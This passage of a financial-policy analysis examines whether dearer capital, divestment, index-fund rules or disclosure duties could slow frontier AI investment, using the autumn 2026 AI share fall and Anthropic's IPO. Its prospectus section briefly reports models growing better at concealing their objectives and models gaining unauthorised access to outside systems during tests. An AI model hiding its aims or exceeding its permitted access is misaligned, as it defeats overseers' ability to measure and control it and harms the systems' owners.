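These studies mostly cover ordinary changes in financing. The closest precedent for a severe shock is the collapse of telecoms shares between 2000 and 2002. In the late 1990s, new companies had sold shares and high-yield bonds to build fibre-optic networks, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. When investors lost confidence, Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt. Capital spending by US telecoms companies fell from about $118 billion in 2000 to about $57 billion in 2003, according to the trade association USTelecom.

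A loss of funding can therefore halve an industry's investment within three years. But the telecoms companies also had far more fibre than customers, so they would have cut their spending even if capital had stayed cheap. AI companies currently have more customers than they have the capacity to serve, and a rule that made capital more expensive would not by itself remove those customers.

US internet traffic roughly doubled each year throughout the crash, because the cables were already in the ground and their new owners could sell capacity cheaply. Chips would be less useful than cables after a similar crash, because newer chips soon make older ones uneconomic to run. Even so, developers could keep training on the chips they had, and research into better algorithms needs fewer new chips than a larger training run does.

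The crash also changed who led the industry. The regional telephone companies had steady income from their customers and survived it. In 2005 and early 2006, two of them bought their weakened long-distance rivals, with SBC acquiring AT&T and Verizon acquiring MCI (formerly WorldCom).

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell repeatedly between October and early December 2026. Shares in neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out, fell first. *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) links their fall in mid-October to a downgrade by Barclays and a warning about infrastructure spending from the research firm Gartner. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes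 this partly to the size of the technology companies' spending plans and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

Democrats won control of Congress in the US midterm elections four days later. On November 5 the Nasdaq fell by more than 5% and investors lost more than $2 trillion, which NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) links to fears that Congress and the states would restrict AI and data centres. The S&P 500, a broader index, fell 4.4%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors were also worried about higher interest rates and tighter lending, which had made it difficult for smaller companies to raise money since late summer, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

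The press reports do not show how much of the fall was due to expected regulation, and most of what investors feared was not financial regulation. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in the US in 2028. Such a pause would directly stop data centres from being built, whatever their owners paid for capital, and share prices would fall because investors expected lower profits.

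Even if a 5% fall in share prices came entirely from investors demanding a higher return, the increase in that return would be small. Suppose a $100 share pays a dividend of $4 that grows by 6% a year, so that its buyers earn 10%. If the price falls to $95 and the dividends stay the same, new buyers earn 10.2%. That increase raises the yearly cost of a chip by about 0.6%, so a company would want at most 0.6% fewer chips.

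Nvidia's shares fell a week later for a different reason. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over a personal scandal that also raised national security concerns. The shares fell as much as 14% that day, cutting the company's value by up to $601 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns*. The board reinstated him on November 23, and the shares rose 31.5%, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). They were still about a third below their October record, according to NextShark's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO, 11 days after he resigned*. The episode is not evidence about regulation, but the sharp rise in CoreWeave's and Nebius's shares when Huang returned showed how much the neoclouds depend on Nvidia, which has invested in several of them.

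AI shares recovered only briefly, then fell again on December 4 after a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets. Yet an index of chip companies was 32% higher than at the start of the year, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). So chipmakers could still sell shares on better terms than in January.

### Whether companies cut their spending

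No large AI company is known to have cut its spending plans because of these falls. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, but it did so before the elections, because outside suppliers were late. It expects spending to grow faster in the first half of 2027, when the delayed capacity arrives, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

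A week after the election sell-off, Nebius even increased its spending forecast for 2026, from $20–25 billion to about $27 billion, and announced $40–45 billion for 2027, according to CNA's *Nebius pares back 2026 revenue forecast on capacity delays, shares slump* (2026). Its shares fell nearly 12% before the market opened that day, partly because of the higher spending.

Industrial, energy and mining companies around the world lost about $4.2 trillion in value after June as investors became less confident about data centres. But construction had not slowed and suppliers' order books were at record levels, according to an analyst quoted in Okaz's *فقدت 9.4 تريليون دولار..هل ينحسر الاستثمار بمراكز البيانات المرتبطة بالذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, an Arabic account of a Financial Times report.

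It is too early to conclude that share prices have no effect, because companies do not usually abandon half-built data centres and the hyperscalers normally announce their plans for the coming year in January and February. Spending growth may already be easing. Grace Peters of J.P. Morgan Private Bank, in a column published by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, notes that three hyperscalers spent less in the third quarter than analysts had forecast. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). If the hyperscalers' budgets for 2027 grow as fast as those for 2026, the autumn's falls in share prices will have had little effect on their spending plans.

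### Which developers would slow down

The neoclouds' financing costs have risen much more than the hyperscalers'. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18% by November 25. If all of CoreWeave's money cost 18% instead of 10%, the yearly cost of its chips would rise by 23%, and it would want between 6% and 23% fewer of them. These figures probably overstate the change, because the yield includes compensation for the risk of default and CoreWeave also has cheaper loans. But some lenders refuse to lend to neoclouds at any interest rate. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's chief executive said its finance arm has not lent to them, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low* (2026).

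Dearer capital would affect the hyperscalers too. Reuters reports that the cost of insuring Alphabet's debt against default also reached a record. In their latest quarter, the hyperscalers and Oracle together paid for about 14% of their property and equipment purchases from reserves or outside money, according to PYMNTS Intelligence. Nebius, by contrast, spent $7.3 billion in a quarter when its revenue was under $1 billion.

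Neoclouds can get some of their funding from customers instead of investors. Nebius expects advance payments and loans secured on existing contracts to cover 75–85% of its spending in 2027. Microsoft and Meta have both signed large contracts with the company, so some of their profits already pay for equipment that Nebius could not easily finance alone. A hyperscaler that pays in advance also decides who uses the chips. If lenders withdrew, neoclouds might build nearly as many data centres but rent more of them to Microsoft and Meta and fewer to independent developers.

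Peters suggests that the hyperscalers could even gain. When new data centres become harder to build, existing ones are worth more, and their owners can charge higher rents. Investors seem to have reasoned similarly the day after the elections. The hyperscalers' shares held up at first because slower construction might restrain their spending, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*. They fell the next day, but by much less than the neoclouds' shares. Alphabet lost 1.5% and Nebius lost 15%.

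Among frontier developers, more expensive capital would probably affect OpenAI first. Its sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below target, and it may list on the stock market in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. If investors paid less for its shares, it would have to sell more of the company or buy less compute. Anthropic has already listed and can wait to raise more, but its shares fell below their offer price within days, and selling more at that level would raise less money per share.

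A long period of more expensive capital would therefore favour Google, which can draw on its own profits, over OpenAI and eventually over Anthropic. This effect would be smaller if Google used some of those profits to support Anthropic. Google and the other hyperscalers might choose to develop AI more slowly once fewer competitors were close behind, but investors could still press them to use their lead.

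It is uncertain whether the new leader would be more careful. The Future of Life Institute's safety index of summer 2025 gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. If those grades are right, more expensive capital would move research away from the somewhat more careful companies. But the grades are more than a year old, and the gaps between the top three are small.

Evidence from other industries suggests that a shortage of money can make a company less careful. Nancy Rose studied 35 large US airlines using data from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterwards, particularly the smaller ones. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, found that worker injuries rose when companies had more debt or lost cash flow, and fell when they received extra cash. An AI developer's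 safety team is easier to cut than an airline's maintenance crew, because regulators require the maintenance and customers notice when a plane is grounded.

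## Whether refusing to invest makes capital dearer

When an investor sells its shares in a company, another investor pays for them, so the company neither gains nor loses money. Divestment therefore raises the company's cost of equity only if it lowers the price at which the company can sell new shares.

The price falls because the remaining investors have to own more of the company. Suppose ten people each own a tenth of an oil company, and two of them sell because they think oil is wrong. The other eight must now own an eighth each, 25% more than before, so a drop in the oil price would hurt them more. They will accept the extra risk only for a higher expected return, so they offer less for the shares. The discount can be tiny if oil shares mostly rise and fall with other shares, because the eight can then replace some of their bank shares with oil shares and hardly change their overall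 risk.

### How many investors would have to refuse

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, express this mechanism as a formula. In simplified notation it is:

Δr = m × v × g/(1 − g) × (1 − ρ²)

Here Δr is the rise in the return that investors require from the boycotted companies, relative to other companies. The market risk premium, m, is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets such as government bonds. The boycotted companies make up a fraction v of the stock market, and the boycotters own a fraction g of investors' wealth. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely the boycotted shares move with the rest of the market, and equals 1 if the two move in exact proportion. The last term is the part of the boycotted shares' movements that other shares do not reproduce.

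For their main estimate, Berk and van Binsbergen treat a US company as boycotted if it is not in FTSE4Good, an index of companies that meet social and environmental standards. The boycotted companies make up 27% of the market, and their shares have a correlation of 0.93 with the others. Funds with social or environmental criteria hold 2% of the money in mutual funds. With a risk premium of 6%, the required return rises by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). For the $30,000 chip in the previous section, that adds about $1.30 to a yearly cost of $10,500.

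Different inputs change the estimate, but the effect stays small. Industry groups that promote responsible investing put the boycotters' share of wealth as high as 33%, which would raise the cost of capital by 10.6 basis points. If the boycott covers only shares that no socially conscious fund holds, v is 18%, the correlation is 0.8 and the increase is 0.79 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that boycotters would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. With their main inputs, boycotters would need about 82% to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

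AI shares might be harder to replace than the shares outside FTSE4Good, because they are a large part of the market and few other companies offer the same prospects. If the boycotted companies made up 40% of the market and had a correlation of 0.8 with the rest, investors with about 54% of all wealth would still have to refuse to invest before the required return rose by one percentage point. A boycott of Anthropic alone would cover a much smaller share of the market.

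An older model, from Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner's *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001), has a lower threshold for a boycott to make polluting companies clean up. If cleaner equipment costs $70 million, for example, a company switches only once the boycott lowers its value by more than that. With realistic inputs, more than 20% of investors had to take part before any company switched, and at the time green investors controlled at most 10% of funds. The 20% threshold applies to companies that can escape the boycott by reforming. An AI developer could escape a boycott over safety by testing its models better, but escaping a boycott of frontier AI would mean giving up its main business.

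### South Africa, tobacco and fossil fuels

The campaign against apartheid is the best-known test. About 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan, 1999) used event studies, which compare a share's movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the rest of the market. It found that news of boycotts, new laws and corporate withdrawals from South Africa had little discernible effect on the value of the banks and companies that did business there.

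The three economists explain that South Africa was only a small part of these companies' business, so a boycott could hardly have moved their share prices much, even if it had made their South African operations worthless. Anthropic and OpenAI have no large business besides AI, so the South African result is weak evidence that a boycott would affect them equally little. Event studies also miss any effect that investors anticipated before the announcement.

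Alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies are a closer comparison, because investors object to their main product. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared these "sin stocks" with shares in similar industries. Institutions such as pension funds, universities and banks held about 23% of the average sin company and 28% of the average comparable company. Mutual funds and independent investment advisers did not avoid sin stocks, which suggests that the difference came from institutions with a reputation to protect.

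Between 1965 and 2006, sin stocks returned 0.26 percentage points a month more than comparable stocks, after adjusting for size, valuation and other traits known to affect returns. Excluding tobacco stocks, the difference was about 2.5% a year. Sin companies were also valued 15–20% lower than similar companies. Hong and Kacperczyk found a similar extra return in Canada and seven European markets, though with less statistical certainty.

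An extra return of 2.5% is far more than Berk and van Binsbergen's formula would give. In 2001 social screens covered about 12% of professionally managed assets in the US. If sin stocks made up 2% of the market and had a correlation of 0.7 with the rest, the formula predicts an extra return of less than one basis point, against the 250 that Hong and Kacperczyk measured. The gap may arise because Berk and van Binsbergen assume that everyone outside the boycott will buy cheap shares until the bargain disappears, while Hong and Kacperczyk think that too few investors have the money and freedom to do so.

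Something other than the boycott may have caused the extra return. Tobacco companies faced large lawsuits, and investors would want compensation for that risk whatever they thought of smoking. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi proposed another explanation in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017). Shares in companies that are highly profitable and invest cautiously have tended to do well in every industry, and sin companies have both traits. Once Blitz and Fabozzi allowed for these traits, they found no extra return. Swedroe reports in *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* that a separate test by Richey gave almost the same result. The extra return fell from 2.5% a year to 0.1% when Richey accounted for profitability and investment.

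This is a strong objection, but accounting for cautious investment may remove part of the effect being tested. A company whose capital is expensive should invest less, so cautious investment could be a result of the boycott as well as an alternative explanation for the returns. Even if the boycott did raise the cost of equity, sin companies could avoid part of that cost by borrowing, and Hong and Kacperczyk found that they borrowed more than other companies with similar finances.

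Studies of fossil-fuel divestment campaigns have found some signs of an effect. Truzaar Dordi and Olaf Weber (2019) studied the 200 oil, gas and coal companies with the largest reserves, and found that their share prices fell more than expected in the days around prominent divestment announcements. Investors may have been reacting more to fear of future climate laws than to the loss of a few shareholders. Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues (2021) found that, across 33 countries from 2000 to 2015, oil and gas companies raised less new capital where more investors had pledged to divest. But those countries may also have had stricter climate policies and poorer prospects for oil.

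Managers' beliefs about their companies' cost of capital suggest a larger effect than Berk and van Binsbergen estimated. *Climate Capitalists* (2023), by Niels Gormsen, Kilian Huber and Sangmin Oh, uses figures that companies mentioned to investors. Since about 2016, greener companies' figures have been about one percentage point lower than those of the most polluting companies. Part of that gap may come from cheaper capital for green companies, which would not restrain the polluters.

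The table applies these estimates to the same $30,000 chip, with the elasticities of 0.25 and 1 from the previous section.

| Estimate | Rise in required return (percentage points) | Fall in chips owned |
|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen, 2% of wealth boycotting | 0.0044 | Less than 0.02% |
| Berk and van Binsbergen, 33% of wealth boycotting | 0.106 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Gormsen, Huber and Oh, green and polluting companies | 1 | 0.7–2.9% |
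| Hong and Kacperczyk, sin stocks without tobacco | 2.5 | 1.8–7.1% |

If frontier developers became as unpopular with investors as casinos, they would own at most about 7% fewer chips, even if the boycott caused all of the extra return. That cut is small compared with the recent growth in the hyperscalers' spending.

### Whether a company short of money behaves worse

A boycott that makes capital more expensive for a company could still do harm, depending on what the company cuts in response. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), by Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue, ranked large US companies by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue and tracked how those emissions changed when financing became cheaper or more expensive. More expensive financing led the most polluting companies to emit more per dollar of revenue. Emissions changed little when financing became cheaper for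 the cleanest companies, many of them insurers and other service businesses with few emissions to cut.

Their explanation is that a cement or power company in financial trouble needs cash soon. Its old plant brings in money immediately, while a cleaner one costs money for years before it earns any. The company therefore keeps the old plant running and postpones replacing it.

One objection is that a company's emissions per dollar of revenue can rise while its total emissions fall. If a company shrinks from $100 million in revenue and 100,000 tonnes of emissions to $70 million and 80,000 tonnes, its emissions per dollar rise by 14%, but its total emissions fall by 20%. Research on banks that stopped lending to coal companies found that some of the companies closed plants. Another objection is that the threat of a boycott might make companies clean up in advance, as in Heinkel and colleagues'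 model. Hartzmark and Shue reply that sustainable investors have mostly rewarded percentage cuts in emissions, which are easiest for companies that already emit little, so the worst polluters have had little reason to change.

An AI developer with less money would probably train fewer large models, which corresponds to the fall in total emissions. It might also test each one less. Safety work can go short of resources even when a developer has plenty of money. OpenAI promised one of its safety teams 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Fortune reported in May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the team, that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

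However, cutting safety work would not save enough to cover a large shortfall. If safety work takes 5% of a developer's budget and the developer must cut spending by 20%, closing the safety department would cover only a quarter of the cut. Most of the rest would have to come from training, research or customer service. A mild shortage of capital might therefore weaken safety and change little else, while a severe one would also slow development.

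Investors may influence a company's behavior more by keeping their shares than by selling them. *Divestment and Engagement* (2024) classifies US public pension funds as green or not by the political party that controlled them. To separate the effect of ownership from the reasons for it, the paper uses changes in fund control caused by state politics and trades that funds made because their other investments had risen or fallen. Companies reduced their emissions when green funds owned more of their stock.

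The funds did not need to campaign for this. A later version of the research, *Influence without Activism*, found no sign that green ownership led to more shareholder proposals or more votes against directors. Managers may have tried to please the shareholders they had. If so, a pension fund that sells its AI shares on principle gives up some influence to a buyer who probably cares less. But Anthropic's managers have less reason to please new shareholders, because the founders control most of the votes.

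### Stigma and the law

Many campaigners hope that a public refusal to invest will make an industry disreputable, and so easier for politicians to restrict. They do not expect it to change the cost of capital directly. In *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013), Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury argued that this stigma matters much more than the direct loss of shareholders. They reviewed earlier campaigns, including those over tobacco, South Africa and the war in Darfur, and found that restrictive laws had followed almost all of them.

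In 1986, Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and banned new American investment in South Africa. A year earlier, Chase Manhattan had stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, and the South African government suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt. South Africa needed those loans immediately and could not easily replace them, whereas a company loses no cash when investors sell its shares to other investors.

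It is hard to tell how much the divestment campaigns contributed to the laws. People who disapprove of an industry both sell its shares and vote for politicians who would restrict it, so the laws might have passed without the campaigns. Campaigns that attracted no support are also less likely to appear in a historical review. But the prospect of a law can affect share prices more than some shareholders selling. Fear of new restrictions on AI contributed to the sell-off after the midterm elections. If divestment made such laws even slightly more likely, that could matter more than its direct effect on required returns.

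### New York City's pension funds

Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's finances and pension funds, made the most prominent attempt by a public investor to delay an AI developer's fundraising. In October 2026 he wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urging the company to postpone its share sale until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Levine cited Amodei's own call for slower development. Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* reports that he also cited the prospectus, which press accounts say warns of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

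Levine had little financial leverage. The funds had $330 billion at the end of August, but only about $7 million of it, or roughly $2 in every $100,000, was in Anthropic, through private equity funds. Anthropic listed five weeks after the letter, and investors wanted far more shares than it sold, so the funds could not have changed the outcome by refusing to invest.

Levine also could not have ordered them to stay away. The board of each of the city's five pension funds must approve that fund's investment decisions, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Can Zohran Mamdani divest NYC from Israel?* (2025). The boards typically include the comptroller, a mayoral appointee and several representatives of the city's unions. They usually give the comptroller's advice a lot of weight, but an AI boycott would need a majority on all five boards to cover the whole $330 billion.

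Levine's office pointed out that the funds' stake would grow without anyone deciding to buy. Some of the city's investments track the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies. Once Anthropic enters the index, the funds will "automatically become long-term investors", a spokesperson said, according to Daily Sabah.

### Changing the rules for index funds

An index fund holds the companies in an index in proportion to their value, usually counting only the shares that the public can trade. When a company joins the index, the fund buys its shares, whatever its managers think of the company. In 2025, BlackRock managed $42.3 billion for New York City's pension funds and State Street managed $8 billion in index investments, according to Newsmax's *NYC Comptroller's BlackRock Clash to Test Mamdani* (2025). If $50 billion of the city's money tracked an index in which Anthropic made up 0.2%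 of the value, the pension funds would own $100 million of Anthropic, about 14 times their stake in October.

The fund normally buys these shares from other investors after the listing, so Anthropic receives nothing from the purchase. Anthropic may benefit when it first sells the shares, because investors will pay more for them if they expect index funds to buy them later. This benefit is probably small. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon's *The Disappearing Index Effect* found that joining the S&P 500 raised a company's share price by more than 7% on average in the 1990s but by less than 1% in the 2010s. Berk and van Binsbergen found an average rise of 0.24% when a company joined FTSE4Good, which they could not distinguish from zero.

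Companies have also raised money without being in a major index. From 2017 to 2023, S&P Dow Jones refused to admit new companies with several classes of voting shares to the S&P 500. Airbnb had such a structure and still raised about $3.5 billion when it listed in December 2020. It joined the index in September 2023, a few months after S&P dropped the rule. The S&P 500 has also traditionally required positive reported earnings over the previous four quarters. If S&P applied that test to Anthropic, the accounting charge on its convertible notes could keep it out of the index for some time, even if its operations were profitable.

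A legal rule that kept all index funds out of frontier AI would have more effect than a voluntary boycott, because it would remove many investors at once. Suppose index funds held a quarter of investors' wealth, and the rule covered every AI company in the earlier example, with 40% of the market's value and a correlation of 0.8. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives a rise of 29 basis points in the required return, which would reduce the number of chips by 0.2% to 0.8%. If the rule covered only newly listed developers worth 5% of the market, the rise would be about 4 basis points. These figures would be too low if, as Hong and Kacperczyk believe, few other investors took the funds' place.

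The broader rule would also be expensive for savers. If AI companies made up 40% of the market and beat the rest by 20 percentage points in a year, a fund without them would fall 8 points behind the index. Pension boards would have to explain that shortfall to their members. Leaving out only Anthropic would cost much less, and New York's boards could do it without a new law by telling their managers to track the Russell 3000 without Anthropic. But their managers could then no longer raise safety with the company as shareholders. BlackRock might not have raised it anyway. It owns more than 5% of about 2,800 US companies, and in February 2025, under pressure from the Trump administration, it said it would not use its talks with executives to try to control those companies.

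## Whether disclosure rules reduce investment

Investors can't boycott a company until they know what it does and whether they own shares in it. Company disclosure rules require a company to describe its business and its risks to anyone who might buy its shares. Investor disclosure rules require pension funds, insurers and asset managers to report what they own. Under merit review, a regulator can block an offer of shares that it judges unfit for the public to buy, even if the company has hidden nothing.

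US federal securities law relies on company disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can require a prospectus to be complete and accurate, but it can't reject an offering because the price is too high or the product is dangerous.

### What counts as a risk

Companies must disclose information that is "material". In 1976 the US Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In 1988 it added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both the event's probability and its size.

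Courts usually assume that a reasonable investor wants to make money, so harm to other people is material mainly when it could cost the company money. Suppose a factory's smoke does $50 million of damage a year to its neighbours' health. That damage is material to a small manufacturer if the neighbours can sue, but it may not be if they can't and customers don't mind.

Human extinction is an extreme case of this. Suppose some investors believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If it did, government bonds would be as useless to them as Anthropic's shares, so the belief gives them no financial reason to prefer the bonds. They might refuse the shares on moral grounds, but each would know that one refusal hardly changes the risk. The risk of a smaller disaster, which bankrupted the developer but left investors' other savings intact, would give them a much better financial reason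 to avoid the shares.

The SEC had no rule specifically about AI risk at the end of 2025, when its Investor Advisory Committee recommended more disclosure of how companies use AI. Developers have to follow the general rule, which requires a prospectus to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but these disclosures are meant for the public rather than investors in particular.

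In the EU, a prospectus must likewise describe risks that are material and specific to the company. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the AI Office, but not to shareholders. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive is broader than US law because it requires companies to report the harm they do to people and the environment as well as the risks to themselves ("double materiality"). In early 2026 the EU limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in revenue. None of the directive's standards deals specifically with catastrophic AI risk.

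US attempts to widen disclosure have gone badly. In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have made listed companies report material climate risks and, for many larger ones, their own greenhouse gas emissions. The rule has never taken effect. The SEC suspended it in April 2024, after opponents sued, and stopped defending it in March 2025. That September a federal appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again.

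### Anthropic's warnings

Few companies have warned investors of worse risks than Anthropic did before its share sale. Of the 335 pages in its October 2026 filing, 93 describe risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX described its risks in 38 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

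Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it too much autonomy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company acknowledged people had raised such concerns "both within our organization" and outside it. According to Mills, the company also warned that its models might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well they follow human intentions.

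Some of the warnings were about events that had already happened. Financial Express reports that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours. Mills reports that this happened during cybersecurity tests, and that Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Anthropic often described these dangers by how they could harm the company. For example, safety measures that fell behind the models could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", all of which could damage the business. An accident at another developer could also hurt Anthropic by turning the public against the whole industry. This wording fits a law under which harm to outsiders is material mainly when the company also suffers.

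Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates the danger. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats its models' misbehaviour mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors may therefore have skimmed the warnings.

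### How investors responded

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for up to $64.4 billion, according to Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*. It sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion before the underwriters' extra shares, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut* reports. That was 26% more than the most Anthropic had planned to raise two weeks after publishing its warnings.

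Institutions ordered well over $500 billion of shares in Anthropic's IPO and individuals ordered another $115–120 billion, according to an unnamed source quoted in Hughes's *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*. Together, these orders were at least 7.6 times the $81.3 billion on offer. More than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that placed orders received no shares.

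The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both fell more than 2% that day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower* reports that the shares lost 8.5% the next day. The average first-day gain for US offerings since 1980 is just under 20% in Ritter's records, so the banks do not seem to have needed an unusually low price to find buyers.

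The warnings did not prevent the sale. It is much harder to tell whether they lowered the price, because nobody can observe what investors would have paid for the company without them. SpaceX is a poor comparison because it has a different business and went public in a different market. Its warnings were shorter, and it received fewer orders, just over $350 billion for a $75 billion offering.

The warnings were also already public. According to Nolan, Dario Amodei had previously put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Investors who took him seriously could have accounted for the danger years earlier, and if they had, repeating it in a prospectus would not affect their decisions. Prediction markets on Anthropic's value fell by about 4% in late October, but Mowshowitz attributes this to slower growth in quarterly revenue.

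Several things besides investors' indifference to the danger could explain the demand for Anthropic's shares. The company's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed* notes that companies sometimes set a low initial price range, expecting to raise it later. The order book also overstates demand, because the orders were nonbinding and padded (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*).

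Some investors who were wary of the offering gave ordinary financial reasons. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald found the valuation "too rich", and the billionaire Ken Fisher said there are often better times to buy than a company's first days on the market, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, however, cited catastrophic risk in his letter.

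### Disclosure can make capital cheaper

Disclosure can also attract investors, because people pay less for shares when they suspect a company of hiding something. In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure rules for exchange-listed companies to large companies whose shares traded elsewhere. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the companies most affected with listed companies that already followed the rules. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, the most affected companies' shares returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than expected.

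That is a large gain, and the opposite of what people who want financial regulation to slow AI investment are hoping for. But the 1964 rules mostly made companies disclose their finances, and investors would gain less from learning about dangers to other people.

Disclosure also costs money and reveals plans to competitors, which can discourage companies from listing. In 2012 the JOBS Act let smaller US companies file their draft prospectuses confidentially and publish less financial history. *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (Michael Dambra, Laura Field and Matthew Gustafson, 2015) estimates that the act led to 21 more offerings a year, an increase of 25%. The effect was strongest in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, where a company can lose a great deal by revealing its research early.

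A heavier disclosure duty might therefore lead some AI companies to stay private without leaving them short of money. US law does not require a public prospectus for private share sales like those that funded OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in 2026. A rule meant to change how AI companies raise money would have to cover private sales too.

### Mine safety and conflict minerals

A company may change its behaviour when it has to report on itself, even if its investors don't react. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required mine operators that file financial reports with the SEC to include their mines' safety violations in them. Anyone could already look up the violations on a government website, so the law changed only where the information appeared.

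*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. Relative to the other mines, the SEC-reporting companies' mines had an 11% fall in citations for safety violations, a 13% fall in injuries and a fall of about 0.9% in output per worker. The researchers think the main reason was that executives and shareholders became more aware of safety, since they now saw figures they could previously have ignored.

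A rule about greenhouse gases had a similar effect in Britain. From 2013, listed UK companies had to state their emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) found that their emissions fell by about 8% compared with those of similar European companies, while their profit margins did not change significantly. In both cases the companies did less harm but carried on much the same business, so a comparable rule for AI might lower risk without doing much to reduce investment or slow development.

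However, AI developers would be harder to compare than mines. Mine inspectors count violations and injuries the same way at every site, whereas each developer largely chooses its own tests. A developer could also report fewer incidents by searching for them less thoroughly. If models become better at hiding their behaviour, as Anthropic expects, even an honest developer could report better figures while its models became more dangerous.

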